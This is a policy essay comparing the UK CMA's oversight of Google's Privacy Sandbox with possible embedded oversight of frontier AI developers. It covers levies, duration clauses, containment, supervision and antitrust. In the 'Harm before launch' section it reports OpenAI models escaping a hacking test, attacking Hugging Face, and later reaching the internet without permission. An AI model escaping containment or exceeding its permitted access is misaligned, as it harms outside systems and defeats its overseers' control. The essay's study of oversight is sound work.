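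The formula for setting fees can also cause problems. The EU charges the largest online platforms for supervision under its Digital Services Act, but caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profits. Meta complained that loss-making companies paid nothing, however much supervision they needed. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. A levy on AI developers should depend on how much computing they use for training, not on their profits, because a developer can lose billions while building very capable models.

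Public funding gives the companies the least influence, because the regulator's budget doesn't depend on them. But ministers can cut that budget just as the work becomes important. The CMA's Digital Markets Unit gained its powers over the largest technology companies at the start of 2025, and by March 2026 its staff had fallen by 16% (Menon, 2026, *Digital markets unit at UK’s CMA has shrunk since getting powers*). Taxpayers might also fairly ask why they should pay to check products that make other people rich.

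Public funding would still be the best choice if the government guaranteed it for several years and let the regulator pay what METR pays. Raising pay for the 45 people in the low case from the top of the federal scale to the bottom of METR's range would add only about $5 million a year. Governments have been reluctant to pay this much, probably because a young engineer would then earn more than a minister. The UK institute's allowance narrows the gap, but its highest advertised pay in 2025 was about two-thirds of METR's lowest.

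Until that changes, a levy is the better practical option, provided the law frees the regulator from civil service pay scales. The United States has done this with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The board gets its money from a compulsory fee, mostly on the listed companies, and has long paid its staff far more than the government does. In the high case, five AI developers sharing the levy equally would each pay about $23 million a year, or 0.23% of the costs of a developer that spends $10 billion.

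## How the case ended and what the oversight achieved

Whether an AI regulator would be worth even $27 million a year depends on what its oversight would achieve. People who followed the Google case closely disagree about what the CMA's oversight achieved, partly because the case ended before the CMA had to decide anything.

### From a third delay to a user prompt

At the start of 2024, Google planned to remove third-party cookies in the second half of the year. In April it put this off until 2025, the third postponement according to Retail TouchPoints' *Google Again Delays Cookie Deprecation, This Time to 2025* (2024). Google explained in its *Update on the plan for phase-out of third-party cookies on Chrome* that industry, regulators and developers wanted different things, and that the CMA needed time to review test results due by the end of June. Google presented the delay as its own decision,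 but it expected to go ahead in early 2025 only if it reached an agreement with the regulators. IAPP's *UK CMA issues 2024 first quarter report on Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2024) noted that the CMA had asked in its April report for more progress on competition concerns before the removal.

On 22 July 2024, about three weeks after the test results were due, Google gave up on removing the cookies. *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* (Chavez, 2024) announced that Chrome would keep them and ask each user to make a choice about them. Chavez, the Google vice president in charge of the project, said early tests were promising but acknowledged that removing cookies would take a lot of work by many companies and affect everyone in online advertising.

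The ICO (2024) said it was disappointed because it had believed since 2019 that blocking these cookies would be good for consumers. The CMA told The Independent that it would need to consider the new approach carefully and invited comments.

### Nine months of talks on new commitments

In September 2024, the CMA said that the prompt still raised competition concerns and that the commitments would need updating. Some users would turn cookies off, and advertising firms would still depend on Google's tools to reach those people. According to AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month*, new commitments were due for public comment by the end of the year.

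Google was also working on permanent procedures for running the tools. Besides consulting the industry before major changes, it proposed to let companies appeal to an outside body against some decisions, such as a refusal to register them. It would write down its principles for weighing privacy against usefulness, and report annually to the CMA and the ICO on the risk of tracking across sites. In November the CMA thought these procedures could resolve many of its open concerns if they worked, but it worried that Google might write the principles to suit itself.

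The year ended without new commitments. On 11 April 2025 the CMA sent Google questions about its plans. Google replied on 16 April that it had no plans to introduce a third-party cookie prompt, and announced this publicly six days later. In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025) wrote that opinions on cookies still differed, and that privacy technology, AI and regulation had all changed since 2019. Stephen Almond of the ICO told Newman (2025) that his office was "bitterly disappointed" (*Google disappoints UK watchdog with end to plan for third-party cookie prompt*).

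It is unclear whether Google ever offered new commitments. Koran (2025), in *Independence for Whom and from Whom*, an article for the advertising software group Prebid, stated that Google would not offer any. An advertising technology firm told the CMA it understood the same. The CMA replied that the talks had been about the prompt, and did not say whether Google had refused. Google wrote in its *Privacy Sandbox Progress Report* (2025) that new commitments would have addressed any well-founded concerns "if offered and accepted", which suggests it had not formally offered any.

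### Why the CMA released Google

Google asked for release on 7 May 2025. The CMA consulted from 13 June to 4 July and released the company on 17 October, three years and eight months into a six-year term.

Under section 31A(4) of the Competition Act, the CMA may release commitments if the company asks, or if the CMA has reasonable grounds for believing that its competition concerns no longer arise. Under its guidance, it will generally want the concerns to have gone even when a company asks. The CMA decided that its concerns no longer arose, because each depended on the removal of cookies. Rivals could still recognise browsers, so Google would not gain an advantage from their losing that ability, and users kept their existing cookie settings.

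The new tools were also optional, so the CMA thought one biased towards Google would probably do little harm. In its June consultation notice, the CMA (2025) noted that fewer than 20% of sites had adopted Protected Audience auctions.

The CMA applied the legal test to the situation in October 2025 and said it did not have to show that similar concerns could never arise again. It still had discretion to keep the commitments but chose not to, because monitoring them would burden Google, the CMA and other companies for no material benefit.

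### What the 15 respondents feared

All 15 respondents to the consultation opposed releasing Google from its commitments. They included advertising technology firms, industry associations and publishers. The commitments had been meant to protect many of them, which makes their unanimity less striking, but some of their arguments were strong.

Several pointed out that Google could reverse course, since it had said only that it had no plans to restrict cookies, not that it would never do so. In a letter of 7 May, Google went further and said it "will not engage in material signal reduction" in Chrome's normal mode, with exceptions for specific privacy and security problems and for changes in the law.

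The CMA answered that it could rely on these statements because it can fine a company for giving it false or misleading information. That deters lying, but a company can report its plans truthfully and still change them later. Google had already dropped two plans for cookies within nine months.

One publisher asked for thresholds that would bring the commitments back automatically. The CMA replied that there was "no legal means" of doing this. If Google changed its mind, it could change Chrome in an ordinary software update, but the CMA would have to consider a new investigation under the Competition Act or the 2024 digital markets law. Koran warned that the CMA would then have to assemble and train a new team, and that bringing Google's services under the 2024 law could take more than nine months.

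Two respondents suggested a lighter form of oversight, without the technical reviews or quarterly reports. Only Google could offer such a version, but the CMA could have refused for the time being to release Google from its commitments. Google might then have promised to give notice before restricting cookies in return for an end to its other commitments. A court might not have let the CMA hold out for long, since its concerns had gone. Still, a duty to give notice would have been a very small burden on Google and would have addressed much of the industry's fear.

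In its October 2025 decision, the CMA also concluded that one of its main complaints had never been within the scope of the case, because it concerned the market power of Google Ad Manager and not of Chrome. The CMA had objected in three successive reports that Ad Manager would join Protected Audience auctions only if it ran the final round. Google was retiring Protected Audience anyway, but publishers had watched the CMA pursue for almost two years a complaint that it probably could not have forced Google to address.

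### The case that the CMA protected competition

In June 2025 the CMA (2025) said the commitments had "protected competition" by ensuring that Google did not design the Privacy Sandbox to favour its own advertising services. The CMA deserves this credit only if Google would have harmed its rivals without oversight and the oversight prevented that harm.

The harm is plausible because publishers lost revenue in the 2024 tests even with the new tools, while Google's search advertising held up better. Google had first planned to remove cookies by 2022, when the tools were much less developed. The CMA's involvement also gave Google a reason to wait, as Google acknowledged in its April 2024 statement. Koran, who argued against releasing Google from its commitments, agreed that they had prevented anti-competitive outcomes, but he and the CMA disagreed about whether Google would behave as well without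 them.

The CMA's claim about the design of the tools is harder to accept, because its last full report on them, in November 2024, still included the Ad Manager complaint. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that Google's rivals never had to rely on tools that were not ready.

### The loss to privacy

From the ICO's point of view, the case ended badly, because Chrome still allows the tracking that the ICO wanted to stop. Computing's *Google abandons plan to phase out third-party cookies* suggested that regulatory delays might have been the "death blow" to the plan. That is right only if Google would have been willing to remove the cookies had the CMA moved faster or stayed away, and if removing them would have left people with more privacy than they have now.

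The CMA's requirements made some privacy problems harder to fix. The CMA acknowledged in November 2024 that technical fixes for some privacy risks had to be balanced against possible harm to competition. But it had no veto, and Google never used its right to start the standstill.

Removing the cookies would probably have improved privacy, though by less than Google first promised. Topics, for instance, limited how many of a person's interests one advertising firm could learn. But Google let some companies register more than once, after an extra review, and the CMA feared that they could get round the limit by combining data from their separate registrations. A company that combined data about the same browser from three registrations could identify the person more easily. Google had also decided to leave IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, visible in normal browsing,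 and advertising firms could have used them to rebuild some of the tracking.

The ICO can still act directly against unlawful tracking. When Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies, the ICO said it would consider action against any company, including Google, where it found systematic breaches. Pursuing companies individually would be slower than changing one browser, because thousands of them use these cookies.

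### Google's other reasons to stop

Google may have stopped for reasons that had little to do with the CMA. If so, it would have kept the cookies even without the commitments.

One reason was that Google stood to lose money. In the 2024 tests, advertisers spent less through Google's own buying tools when cookies were missing, and YouTube and Search also lost revenue. Google might have gained on its rivals and still earned less. It changed its plan soon after getting those results, though it has not said they were the reason.

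Weak adoption was another factor. By mid-2025 some firms were withdrawing from Protected Audience because of its running costs and a lack of advertiser demand, according to Google's progress report. These withdrawals came too late to explain Google's July 2024 decision and were partly a result of it, since few firms will pay to maintain a replacement for cookies if cookies are staying. Before the decision, each party had needed something from another. Firms wanted to know whether Google would really remove cookies, Google wanted the CMA's agreement, and the CMA wanted test results from the firms.

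Litigation in the United States explains the second reversal better than the first. Google announced the end of the prompt on 22 April 2025, a day after a trial began in which the government sought the sale of Chrome. Restricting rivals' cookies that week would have given the government an argument for the sale. On 17 April, a judge in a separate case ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the advertising technology market. That ruling cannot have caused the decision, because Google had told the CMA on 16 April that it had no plans for a prompt. Its lawyers may, however, have expected to lose. When Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies in July 2024, neither court had ruled against it.

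The Privacy Sandbox for Android, which the commitments did not cover, offers a rough comparison. It was still in beta in July 2025, and Google had not removed any of the identifiers that advertisers use on Android. In October Google retired the main tools on Android and Chrome together. The Android project got no further than the Chrome one even without the commitments, which is some evidence that Google had reasons to stop besides the CMA's oversight. But the two projects shared tools and customers, so Chrome's problems may also have held back the Android project.

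The most likely explanation is that the CMA's involvement helped delay the removal of the cookies until tests showed how much it would cost, and Google then kept them for commercial and legal reasons. Google's internal papers from the first half of 2024 could confirm or refute this, but they could not show what would have happened to publishers if Google had removed the cookies in 2022, or how many trackers would have switched to fingerprinting.

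### Forty-four months without a decision

A harsher judgement is that the process produced a lot of work and no decision. One respondent to the 2025 consultation said taking part had sometimes been very expensive. Two others said they had lost money because of Google's change of direction and were unsure whether to invest again. Google heard from advertisers who had grown apathetic after repeatedly preparing for a change that never came.

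Before the case ended, the oversight had changed some designs, such as the rules for sites with a common owner, and had led two dozen outside businesses to test Google's claims. Without the oversight, the public would have known much less about how the tools performed.

However, because the case ended without a decision, the CMA never said how much revenue publishers should have to give up for better privacy. If Google or another browser company tries something similar, it will have to argue that question from the beginning.

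### Chrome and the CMA since the release

On the day of the release, Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire ten technologies, including Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting. He cited low adoption and the industry's doubts about their value. Google kept three smaller tools for separating cookies by site, helping people sign in and detecting fraud. It also said it would work with other browser makers on a shared standard for measuring adverts.

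In November 2025 Google's engineers set out plans to remove the main Privacy Sandbox tools by Chrome 150, due in July 2026. Google's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* reported that Topics was used on 13% of page loads and predicted that its use would fall because Chrome was keeping third-party cookies. Chrome would continue to support these cookies in normal browsing, according to Windows Report's *Google Is Scrapping Privacy Sandbox APIs as Chrome Keeps Third-Party Cookies* (2025). Google also planned to restore the old settings of the 1% of users whose third-party cookies it had blocked for the 2024 experiment. Some of them had been without those cookies for 21 months.

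The CMA has since relied more on the 2024 law, which lets it designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct there. It designated Google in search a week before the release, and both Google and Apple in mobile platforms five days after it. In February 2026 it announced commitments from both companies on their app stores, including on how they review and rank other companies' apps. These are not binding in the way Google's 2022 commitments were, but the CMA can impose rules if the companies fall short. The app store commitments also concern existing services, so they do not give the CMA a role in designing an unfinished product, as it had in the Privacy Sandbox case.

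Designation solves part of the problem that ended the Privacy Sandbox case. It normally lasts five years and applies to an activity, such as running a search engine, regardless of what the company announces or cancels. The CMA still has to write a specific rule before the company must change anything, but it does not have to prove the company's market power each time.

### Tying duties to what a company does

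An AI developer can change its plans as easily as Google did. Suppose a developer accepts oversight of a planned model called Atlas, cancels it halfway through training, and turns the unfinished version into a programming assistant. If the commitments covered only the Atlas plan, the developer could ask to be released from them because it had cancelled the plan, even though the assistant might be as good at breaking into computer networks as Atlas would have been.

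| What the duty is tied to | Example | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| An announced plan | Waiting before Google removes cookies | When the company drops the plan |
| A named product | Limits on a model called Atlas | When the company renames or replaces the product |
| An activity | Notice before staff use a new model for research | When the company stops doing it |
| A capability | Extra security for any model that can break into a company's network | When the company no longer has such a model |

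Activities are easier to check than capabilities. A monitor can usually tell from access logs whether staff are using a new model, but two competent testers may disagree about whether it can break into a well-defended network. Capabilities are closer to the danger, though, and a rule based on them also covers a model that the developer trained cheaply or bought from someone else. It makes sense to use activities to decide when the developer must give notice and access, and capabilities to decide how strict the safeguards should be.

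The draft clauses for an AI developer already cover models under any name, but they do not say how the commitments end. Google's limits on the use of personal data, which were to apply only once cookies had gone, are a useful precedent. The CMA could not revive commitments it had released, but it could accept a duty that lay dormant until a particular event. An eleventh clause could use the same method:

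11. *Duration.* These commitments last for six years, and cancelling a plan, product or model does not end them. If the developer stops training and using covered models, the regulator will suspend the meetings, reports and monitoring. The developer will give 30 days' notice before it starts again, and all the duties will then resume.

A suspended duty imposes almost no burden, which addresses the CMA's objection to monitoring a plan that no longer exists. But the terms may be badly out of date when they resume. A test that only the best model could pass in 2026 may be easy for a cheap one in 2029, and a limit based on it would then cover models nobody worries about. The developer and the regulator should therefore review the capability thresholds every year, even while the other duties are suspended, and keep the old ones in force until they agree on replacements.

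## Where frontier AI differs from a browser change

Careful drafting can stop a developer from escaping its duties by cancelling or renaming a model. But frontier models differ from browsers in ways that might defeat the CMA's method however well the clauses are written.

### Public danger and commercial disputes

The CMA spent most of its time on disputes over money. Google and its rivals wanted different designs, and there was often a compromise both could tolerate. If the CMA chose badly, some companies would earn less than they should have. An AI regulator cannot look for a middle position when a model might help someone build a weapon. Monthly meetings and goodwill may make officials more likely to compromise when they ought to refuse.

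The Google case involved more than commercial interests, though, since the ICO was there to argue for privacy. Officials who supervise banks and nuclear plants also protect the public while in constant contact with the companies they oversee.

The objection is stronger against giving the job to a competition authority. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert said that offsetting competitive harm with safety benefits was beyond the American agencies' "remit and expertise". An AI regulator could copy the CMA's procedure, but it would need a legal duty to protect safety. The minimum results in the draft clauses would then limit what it could concede in negotiations.

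### Holding back one developer among several

Chrome had one owner, and its main rivals already blocked third-party cookies, so delaying Google gave no other browser an obvious lead. AI developers are racing each other. In July 2026, senior staff at several of them signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). If a regulator delays the most careful developer, a careless one may take the lead.

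Equal waits remove much of this problem. Suppose developer A has a model ready on 1 April and developer B on 15 April. With a 30-day standstill for both, A can use its model from 1 May and B from 15 May, so A keeps its two-week lead. If testers find a fault in A's model and extend its wait to 60 days, A can't use the model until 31 May, and B overtakes A.

That gives A a good reason to fix faults early. But it is unfair and dangerous if B's model has the same fault and B's testers missed it. When a regulator finds a serious fault at one developer, it should immediately check the others for the same fault. It can do this only for the developers it oversees.

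### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Google could have undone a bad change to Chrome with a software update, but nobody can do that for a stolen model. Thieves who have copied its weights can run it on their own machines and strip out its safeguards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) lists the difficulty of stopping dangerous abilities from spreading as one reason frontier AI needs its own rules.

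Many launches can be reversed, because a developer can withdraw a model that customers use on its servers, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. But publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and so is the damage if a model disables a hospital's computers. A regulator needs a firm power to refuse, in advance, steps that could have irreversible effects, because reopening a case, as the CMA threatened to do, would come too late.

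Suppose a 30-day delay costs a developer $50 million, and the theft of its model would cost the public $10 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the developer uses it to cut the chance of theft by more than half a percentage point. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the chance of theft that precisely, but they show why a regulator might reasonably delay a model on evidence that would not have justified delaying a browser tool.

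### Harm before launch

An unfinished advertising tool on a Google server could do little harm to outsiders, but a frontier AI model can attack them while it is still being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face. The immediate consequences were limited, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced security improvements on 18 August. On 20 September another model under test reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI paused training again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

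The draft clauses for an AI developer apply well before launch, but they might still have missed both incidents. Their main standstill lets staff test a new model from the first day, and testing is when these models escaped. A twelfth clause could fill the gap:

12. *Containment.* Before a covered model can act on any computer during training or testing, the monitor will check the barriers between it and outside systems. If a model gets past them, the developer will stop the work at once, tell the regulator within a day, and restart only after the monitor has tested the repair.

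OpenAI's August improvements failed within five weeks. An outside tester might have missed the same gap, but would have had less reason to hurry.

### One country's rules for a global product

Google said in 2021 that it would apply its commitments to the CMA worldwide. Governments care much more about AI than they did about cookies, and they may not let another country's officials slow down their own companies. David Sacks objected even to an American agency, writing that it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

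A foreign regulator also has the least influence while a developer is using a model internally, which is the stage that matters most. The regulator can threaten to keep a model out of its market, and that gives the developer a reason to cooperate before launch. But a company in California that spends six months using a model to build the next one does not need British or European customers for that work.

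*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* describes a possible "London Effect", in which British rules influence foreign companies without directly regulating them. The Google case is a fairly good example, but it is less clear that an AI developer would follow a British rule outside Britain if doing so delayed its best model by a month.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further by proposing an international agency to monitor national systems of oversight. Countries would have a reason to join because members would get access to advanced chips. The paper acknowledges that the equivalent system for nuclear energy took decades to build.

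Until something like that exists, the developer's home government is best placed to put inspectors inside the company. Dario Amodei responds to the worry about China that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That answer depends on the lead lasting, so a regulator should check every year whether it has.

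### The case for supervising developers continuously

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues for a stronger version of what the CMA did. He defines supervision as the power to obtain a company's internal information without opening an investigation, combined with the power to use judgement about how to respond. Bank supervisors, for example, read internal risk assessments, interview staff at every level, and can require changes when something worries them.

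Wills would bar companies from training models above a certain size unless they submit to supervision. At first, officials might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a launch, order changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

Google's commitments gave the CMA some supervisory powers, but only over one project and with Google's consent. Supervision of a whole company continues even if the company cancels a particular plan. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also argued that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach suits frontier AI because the danger can begin before there is a named model for the law to cover.

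In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argued that governments should supervise an industry only where no other approach would work and where the goal justifies giving officials so much discretion.

In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Bennett argued that only banking and nuclear power get the most intensive supervision because both are complex, can become dangerous between scheduled inspections, and can do enormous damage. There are also few enough nuclear plants and large banking groups to watch closely. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and the Federal Reserve applies its fullest supervision to eight banking groups. Bennett estimated that three to six American companies were at the AI frontier.

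In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of those eight groups. Teams of that size at five AI developers would require 75 to 100 people, more than the 30 to 60 embedded staff in the budget above. Supervisors spend most of their time reading reports, some of which the largest banks send daily. They also ask managers questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" An AI supervisor could ask the same question of a team that believed its model could not reach the internet.

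### The record before bank failures

Bank supervisors examined individual companies closely before the 2008 financial crisis but neglected risks that arose between them. They have since made more use of stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope if others got into trouble, and of "horizontal" examinations, which investigate one issue at several banks at once. AI developers could also share a weakness, for instance if they all relied on the same flawed method for detecting deception.

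Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew about $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at every plant, but it still had a near miss. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year, but then let it run until February. Soon afterwards, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial loss had strongly influenced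 the delay.

In both cases officials knew enough to worry but did not act firmly enough. AI supervisors would probably find it even harder to act, because banks and nuclear plants have widely accepted measures of risk and AI does not. Bennett thinks the lack of accepted measures strengthens the case for flexible judgement. But it also makes an expensive order harder to justify, so some stops should be automatic when a model misses a minimum result.

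The record may look worse than it is, because failures become public while most successes stay confidential. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors. In a 2020 study, the economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared these banks with others of similar size that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks with more supervision had less risky loans and did not grow more slowly or earn less. The economists had ties to the Federal Reserve, but their study is better evidence than a list of famous failures.

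Wills acknowledges other drawbacks. Companies may not know what will satisfy an official, officials may use their discretion arbitrarily, and a regulator that holds secrets attracts hackers. Discretion also makes regulatory capture more harmful.

To reduce the security risk, Bennett proposes that officials examine models at the company's offices and never take a copy of the weights away. This protects the weights better than it protects ideas, because an official who visits one developer and then its rival may accidentally reveal something. Separate teams for each developer would reduce that risk but would require more experts, who are already scarce.

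### How competition law cuts both ways

Competition law gave the CMA its power over Google, but the same kind of law is an obstacle for AI developers that want to slow down together.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

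Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in California, as Huamani reported. They allege an illegal agreement that would give customers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

Public replies to an essay seem weak evidence of a binding agreement, but a detailed agreement on training dates would carry much more antitrust risk. Arguing that it improves safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

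Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Others suspect the companies' motives. The Trump administration called their request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

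Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thought existing law allowed more joint safety work than the debate suggested.

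Embedded oversight avoids part of the problem because each developer can make its promises to the regulator, not to its rivals. One text for all the leading developers is still the fairest approach. The regulator should draft it, consult publicly, and have each company sign separately, rather than let the developers settle it together in a private meeting.

Even then, an official's approval may not protect developers in the United States. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that government employees had tacitly approved it. A law that requires every developer to wait would protect them much better than voluntary promises.

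### Licensing, private auditors and liability

The table compares embedded oversight with three other approaches by how quickly each works, what it reveals, and whether it can stop a dangerous step.

| Approach | Speed | Information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded oversight | Days or weeks, while the company is still building | Staff, internal records and models before launch | Weak in the Google case; depends on the law behind it |
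| Licensing | Depends on the queue | Mainly what the applicant submits | Strong, but only at the licensed step |
| Accredited private auditors | Fairly fast if there are enough of them | Internal records within an agreed scope | None, unless a regulator acts on their findings |
| Liability | Usually years after the harm | Extensive, once a court orders disclosure | Little beforehand, except by deterrence |

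Licensing gives a regulator the clearest power to stop a company. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours requiring official approval for frontier AI, and Anthropic has called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

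Sacks warned of long queues for approval, a serious problem when developers launch models so often. Embedded staff could shorten these queues because they would already know the model when the developer applied.

Private auditors could supply skills that a government cannot hire fast enough. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete for developers' business under government oversight. The danger is that developers choose the most lenient regulator. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from an American advocacy group, would let developers choose accredited verifiers but also require them to accept government-assigned audits.

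Liability works without inspectors, and it covers small developers that a regulator may never visit. But it deters a company only up to what the company can pay. A developer worth $500 billion that risks causing $2 trillion of damage can lose at most a quarter of that amount. Victims may also struggle to prove which model harmed them.

These methods work better together. Embedded staff should follow a model through training and internal use, and the regulator should require a licence for the few irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a highly capable model. Auditors assigned by the government can check access logs and other straightforward facts.

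A separate group should review the embedded team's advice before any decision on the licence, because officials who have spent months approving a developer's safeguards may be slow to admit that they missed something.

Liability should stay in force even for a developer that has followed every instruction. Amodei takes this view too, and wants regulation in addition to liability. If a licence protected the developer from lawsuits, its staff would have less reason to report a danger that the inspectors missed.
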